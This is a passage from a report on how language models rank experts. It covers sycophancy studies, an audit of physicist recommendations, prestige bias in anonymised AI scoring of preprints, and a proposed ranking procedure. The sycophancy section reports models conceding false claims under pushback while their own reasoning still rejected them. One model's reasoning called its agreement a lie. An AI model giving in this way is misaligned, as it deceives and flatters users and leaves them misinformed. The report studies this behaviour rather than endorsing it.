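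Rankings of experts share several features with the questions on which models gave way most. There is no agreed order, so a model that reasons for longer has no solution to check its answer against. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that repeated requests can produce mostly different names, which suggests a great deal of uncertainty. Because many criteria are defensible, a model can justify a new order without stating anything false.

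Pushback may therefore change rankings more easily than factual answers, but this is an inference, since none of these studies tested rankings of people. The results for policy questions are a reason for caution, because those questions have no agreed answer either, yet the models gave way in only 13.1% of conversations. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Grok 4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Yang and colleagues attribute the low overall rate to training that makes models avoid taking sides. Models might treat a ranking of named people as similarly delicate, or as a matter of taste on which they can defer to the user.

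The 77% figure for personal choices is also an imperfect guide, because supporting a user's decision about their own life can be appropriate. Some parts of a list, such as whether a person exists or has ever published on coral, should be as firm as any other fact.

### Long arguments

Some users argue for much longer than three turns. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a stubborn user who held a false belief and adapted each message to the previous reply, for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often four commercial models had endorsed the false belief by a given turn, across 100 questions. The figures include cases where the model's first answer was already wrong, which made up between 2% and 8% of the total for each model.

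| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

These rates are hard to reconcile with the 1.3% that Yang and colleagues found for simple facts. Conversation length can't fully explain the difference, because the rates were already high by turn five and Yang and colleagues' conversations had four turns. Tang and colleagues' simulated user tailored its arguments and asked questions that contained false assumptions. Their conversations also ended after a single concession, whereas Yang and colleagues' models could recover by the last turn.

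The models' reasoning suggests that many of these concessions were sycophantic. Among models with readable reasoning, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the concessions examined. A model that the user had persuaded would presumably have dropped it. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and DeepSeek V4 Pro conceded at turn 12 although its reasoning described agreement as a lie.

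Tang and colleagues link emotional appeals more closely than any other tactic to weakening answers, while Yang and colleagues found that such appeals added nothing. The comparison by Yang and colleagues is fairer because they used every style of pressure on every question. In *SPINE*, the study by Tang and colleagues, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's answers were already weakening.

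### When the list should change

A model that never changed its list would also be unreliable. The ranking should change if a user shows that one of the five experts has retracted their main result, or that the list omits the person who discovered the effect in question.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of change in four small models. When the user merely suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers. When it received a reference note with supporting evidence, it corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. Qwen3 8B did better overall, giving up 17.1% of its correct answers and correcting 53.7% of its wrong ones. All four models corrected fewer answers when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

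Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. On fact-checking questions, such training made Llama 3.1 8B yield to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but corrections also fell by about 50 points. On questions about obscure people and things, however, yielding fell by 42 points and corrections rose by about 10 points.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus adopted 27% and Sonnet 98%, so Opus's lower rate with users doesn't by itself show that it is much better. In half of these cases the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. Prompts that warned models against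 deferring to users also made them less likely to accept suggestions from trustworthy sources.

Shapira and colleagues think that models give a user's claim too much weight as evidence, rather than trying to please the user. They found that a user's false claim had about as much effect even when the model was told that only an independent grader would see its answer. This explanation fits cases where the user makes a single suggestion better than it fits the results of *SPINE*, in which models conceded points that their own reasoning still rejected.

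An experimenter could test whether a model changes a ranking for good reasons by having it rank five researchers, then sending different messages about the one ranked second. If the user only calls that researcher overrated, the ranking should stay the same. If the user supplies a paper showing that the researcher's main result failed to replicate, the researcher should drop. In both cases, the other four should stay in the same order relative to one another, apart from the variation seen when the ranking is repeated without pushback, because the user has said nothing about them.

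## What instructions, web search and hidden names change

A user can change how a model produces a list of experts rather than dispute the list afterwards. Telling the model to disregard prestige only partly removes the effect of prestige labels. The user can also adjust the model's settings, ask for a more balanced list, let the model search the web, or remove the names from the evidence.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested the first three of these in LLMScholarBench, their audit of physicist recommendations. They sent the same kinds of request as the earlier physics audit to 22 models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Most models answered each request twice a day for 31 days from 19 December 2025, with up to three attempts each time. The two Gemini models ran for ten days in October 2025.

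The audit has nine measures. Five describe the quality of the answers: refusals, whether the model returned a usable list, duplicate names, consistency across answers, and factuality. The other four describe who appears: whether the people named have written papers together, how similar their careers are, diversity, and parity.

Diversity and parity sound alike but can move in opposite directions. If p is the share of a list in each of k categories, such as genders, diversity is

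−Σ p log p / log k.

It is 0 when everyone is in one category and 1 when all categories are equally common. Parity compares p with q, the category's share among all the physicists in the database:

1 − ½ Σ |p − q|.

It equals 1 minus the share of the list that would have to change category to match the field. The next table shows both measures for an invented field that is 80% men and 20% women.

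| List | Diversity | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 0 | 0.80 |
| 80% men, 20% women | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Half men, half women | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| All women | 0 | 0.20 |

An all-male list has higher parity than a gender-balanced one. Neither number measures expertise, so users have to decide which one, if either, they want a list of experts to improve.

### Results before any changes

On average across the 22 models, most of the physicists named were real, but they often failed to meet the other conditions in the request.

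| Request | Real physicists | Names that meet the condition | Overlap with previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 95% | – | 0.56 |
| Top 100 | 86% | – | 0.28 |
| Condensed matter physics | 90% | 59% | 0.26 |
| Physics education research | 82% | 48% | 0.34 |
| Active in the 1950s | 97% | 77% | 0.45 |
| Active in the 2000s | 89% | 77% | 0.29 |
| Early career | 73% | 15% | 0.13 |
| Senior | 90% | 80% | 0.32 |

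An overlap of 0.56 means two consecutive top-five lists typically shared three or four names. Across all requests, the share of real physicists ranged from 63% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to 93% for DeepSeek V3.1.

The refusal rates are harder to trust. Llama 3.3 70B was counted as refusing 91% of attempts, yet it returned a usable list almost every time. If each attempt had a 91% chance of refusal, three attempts would produce a list only about a quarter of the time. Espín-Noboa and Méndez identified refusals by searching for words such as "because", which may have counted many ordinary answers as refusals.

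### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature makes a model name its most likely choice less often, but gives it no new information about anyone. At a temperature of T, the model raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a model would name one physicist 80% of the time and two others 10% each at a temperature of 1, then at a temperature of 2 it would name the first about 59% of the time and the others about 21% each.

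Espín-Noboa and Méndez tried seven temperatures from 0 to 2. At higher temperatures, most models returned fewer usable lists, named fewer real physicists and varied the names more between answers. The mix of genders, ethnicities and career profiles barely changed. A user who raises the temperature to find overlooked experts will therefore probably get different names but a similar mix of people.

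Six models gave their best combination of real names and usable lists at the lowest setting, 0, but Mistral Medium 3 did so at 1.5.

### Asking for a balanced list

The researchers also added conditions to the request for the top 100 physicists. In some prompts, they asked for a diverse list without specifying the kind of diversity. In others, they asked for equal numbers by gender or ethnicity, for members of one group only, or for people with more or fewer than 1,000 citations.

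Asking for equal numbers of men and women made the lists more diverse by gender, but fewer of the people named were real and parity hardly changed. A general request for diversity improved only the gender mix and also led to fewer real names. Factuality was lowest when the prompt asked only for women, only for Black physicists or only for people with few citations. The researchers describe most of these effects as modest and show them in charts, without exact figures.

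The request for people with few citations is the closest to what a user would ask to find experts the usual lists overlook. Models recognise fewer of these people, which probably explains why they invent more names, though some of the apparent inventions may be real scientists missing from the records.

### Searching the web

Web search gives a model text about people it may have learned little about in training. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested the effect of search on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Factuality stayed the same or rose slightly. It had little room to rise, since about 90% of the names were already real without search.

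Search also reduced the gender and ethnic diversity of the people named and made their careers slightly more alike. The researchers suggest that this is because web search finds people who are visible online, who tend to be senior or based in richer countries. If so, search adds a second source of popularity bias to the one in the training text.

With search, both models generally returned fewer usable lists, and their answers usually varied more. Some of the extra variation in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers may come from its temperature, which the researchers set to 0.75 without search and 1.0 with it. Search did help Pro decline more requests that made no sense, such as finding the physicist "twin" of a fictional person. Combining search with a request for balance brought little further gain in diversity or parity.

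These are 2025 models, and newer ones can search for longer and read more of what they find. A model that reads a candidate's papers might do better than one that reads the first page of search results, but this audit can't show whether it does.

No intervention improved both factuality and parity, and Espín-Noboa and Méndez think the tension may be built into the task as they tested it. Switching models can still improve both, which suggests that the tension isn't inevitable. Two DeepSeek models gave 91% and 93% real names, with gender parity of about 0.7, whereas Llama 3.3 70B gave 85% real names, with parity of 0.54.

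Parity is also the wrong target for some requests. The models' parity by citations was only 0.31 to 0.44, so 56% to 69% of the people on a typical list would have to move to a different citation group for the list to match the field. Some of this difference is appropriate in a list of leading experts.

### Hiding names

Hiding prestige labels removed their effect on the coding agents that Betley and colleagues tested. But removing names, universities and journals from a paper still leaves many clues about who wrote it. Only a few groups may work on the subject. The methods may require a particle accelerator or brain scans from 50,000 people, which few institutions can provide. Writing style, references to "our earlier work" and the choice of data can also point to an author.

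How often a model can use such clues depends on the paper. In Howell and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini recognised most of the PNAS articles, which had received press coverage. ChatGPT, however, could rarely trace an ordinary abstract to its department or journal. Anonymity is therefore probably least effective for famous work, where users most need it.

Hiding names can't remove the influence of resources, because resources affect the work itself. *Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a public catalogue of automated reviews, scores biomedical papers after removing titles, names, affiliations, venues and dates. Papers with major grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) averaged 6.95 out of 10, and papers without funding averaged 5.44. The funded papers may really be better, either because the agency chooses better projects or because its money pays for more thorough experiments.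 Which explanation is right matters for ranking people, because a researcher with a large budget may produce a stronger paper than an equally expert colleague without one.

Having models judge work with the names hidden is more realistic now than it was with earlier models. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-generated reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They compared written reviews of articles, so the result doesn't establish that models can rank researchers correctly.

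### A "prestige-free" ranking of preprints

The company QED Science (2026) removed identifying information from 57,455 biology preprints (papers posted before journal review) and had its AI system score them for originality and validity. It published the 574 top-scoring preprints as "The 1%". The company says its system judges a paper's claims and evidence, not its writing style.

Ran Blekhman, whose lab has studied the same preprint server, bioRxiv, doubts that the result is unaffected by prestige. In *My Peer Review of The 1%*, he counted the institutions of all the authors on the list. Well-known institutions such as Harvard, Stanford, MIT and the Broad Institute appeared most often. Nine of the top ten institutions were in the United States, and 18 of the top 20 were in the United States or Europe.

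A reader replied to the post that strong institutions might produce more strong work, and that the count means little without an estimate of what an unbiased list would look like. The reader is right about the count, because a university can rank far higher through size alone. Suppose authors at one university appear on 2,000 of the preprints and authors at another on 100. If the university made no difference, about 20 papers from the first and one from the second would reach the top 1%.

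Dividing by the number of preprints would correct for size but wouldn't settle the argument. If 60 of the university's 2,000 papers made the list, its rate would be three times the average. That could be because its researchers do better work or have more money, or because the score favours the kind of research done there. One way to separate these explanations would be to pair anonymised preprints that independent specialists consider equally good, and check whether the score still favours those from prestigious universities.

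Blekhman thinks the system learned its bias from experts who work at such universities. That is plausible, since Guy Ronen, the company's vice-president of product, said in Pulse 2.0's interview *QED Science* that the company tunes its reviews with leading scientists and uses customers' ratings to improve its models. He also likened a high score to getting a "prestige-journal stamp" years early. Hiding the names in each preprint wouldn't remove a preference the system had learned from its advisers.

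QED Science's own figures are mixed. The company points out that several smaller funders did better than famous ones. The Mathers Foundation had 9 of its 32 papers (28%) in the top 1%, compared with 2% for the NIH. That is too many to attribute to chance, though with so few papers the foundation's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 45%. NIH-funded papers were still twice as likely as the average paper to reach the top 1%.

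According to JMIR, the company's white paper describes the score as less biased than journal rank. For pairs of papers on which the score and journal rank differed, experts agreed with the score in 75% of decisive cases. Booeshaghi (2026), in *Does your paper really suck?*, explains that the company took these pairs from the papers on which the two measures differed most, so the 75% may not apply to ordinary pairs.

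In another of the company's tests, undisclosed experts had labelled 975 papers as limited, satisfactory or strong. When a limited paper was paired with a satisfactory or strong one, the score ranked the better paper higher 86% of the time, and journal rank did so 80% of the time. On a second comparison of the labels, the figures were 78% and 77%. The score therefore has at most a small advantage over journal rank, which, as Blekhman notes, almost everyone considers a poor measure.

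### A procedure for ranking experts

These results suggest a way to rank experts that relies less on what a model learned about names in training. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, but some evidence supports several of its steps.

| Step | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria before seeing any names | Reasonable, but untested for ranking people | May leave out a strength that nobody anticipated |
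| Gather candidates from a database | Tested for finding papers | Misses people whose work the database lacks |
| Verify identities | Audits match names automatically, but namesakes cause errors | Checking by hand |
| Compare anonymised evidence in pairs, in both orders | Partly tested on papers and applications | Preparing the evidence, and two requests per pair |
| Repeat the comparisons | Tested on scores for papers | Several times as many requests |
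| Report ties | Follows from the statistics | No neat top five |

Suppose a city wants to use a language model to rank specialists in flood defence. It could write down in advance that correct predictions about past floods count most and experience with similar rivers second. This makes it harder for the city or the model to choose criteria later that happen to suit a famous candidate.

The candidates should come from a database because models can invent people and papers. *OpenScholar* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, then a leading model, made up citations 78% to 90% of the time, while a system that searched 45 million papers cited as accurately as human experts. Taking only the 12 most cited people from the database would again favour the famous, so the city could instead include everyone with several recent papers on the subject. If hundreds qualify, it will need a quick way to shorten the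 list, and any quick filter may exclude good people.

Each name must then be matched to the right person. Espín-Noboa and Méndez count a namesake as a match, which is good enough for estimating how often models invent people, but in a ranking it could credit one person with another's papers. Permanent researcher identifiers and lists of co-authors help prevent this. The researchers recommend searching for candidates and matching names in separate steps, so that a user can trace where an error arose.

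Next, the city summarises each candidate's main results at equal length, leaving out names, universities, journals and funders. If a model writes the summaries, it should work from papers with the names already removed, since a famous name could affect its wording. The city can then ask a model in a separate conversation to guess whom each summary describes. A correct guess suggests that the summary still identifies the candidate, but a wrong guess doesn't prove that it's anonymous.

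Comparing two candidates at a time is simpler than ordering 12 at once, though it takes many more requests. *IDRBench* (2025) used pairwise comparisons, based on earlier research, to rank 30 papers. It used a Swiss tournament, in which each round pairs papers with similar records so far. Ten rounds take 150 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 435. Twelve candidates form only 66 pairs, so the city can compare them all. Showing each pair in both orders, to cancel any advantage from being listed first, takes 132 requests, and doing this five times takes 660.

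Repetition makes the results steadier. In one sample in *Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, reliability rose from 0.86 for a single score to 0.95 for the average of three, where 1 would mean that repeated scores never differed. But repeating a comparison with the same summaries reduces only random variation. The city should also vary which papers represent each candidate, because a result that depends on one choice of papers is weak evidence about the person.

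Finally, the city has to decide which differences are real. Each pair now has ten results. If the model had no preference, it would still split 7–3 or wider about a third of the time, so 7–3 should count as a tie. It would split 9–1 or wider only about 2% of the time, but with 66 pairs that would probably happen once or twice by chance. A pair is also tied if each candidate wins only when listed first. If the comparisons can't separate the first seven candidates, the city can list all seven unranked and choose among them on other grounds, such as availability.
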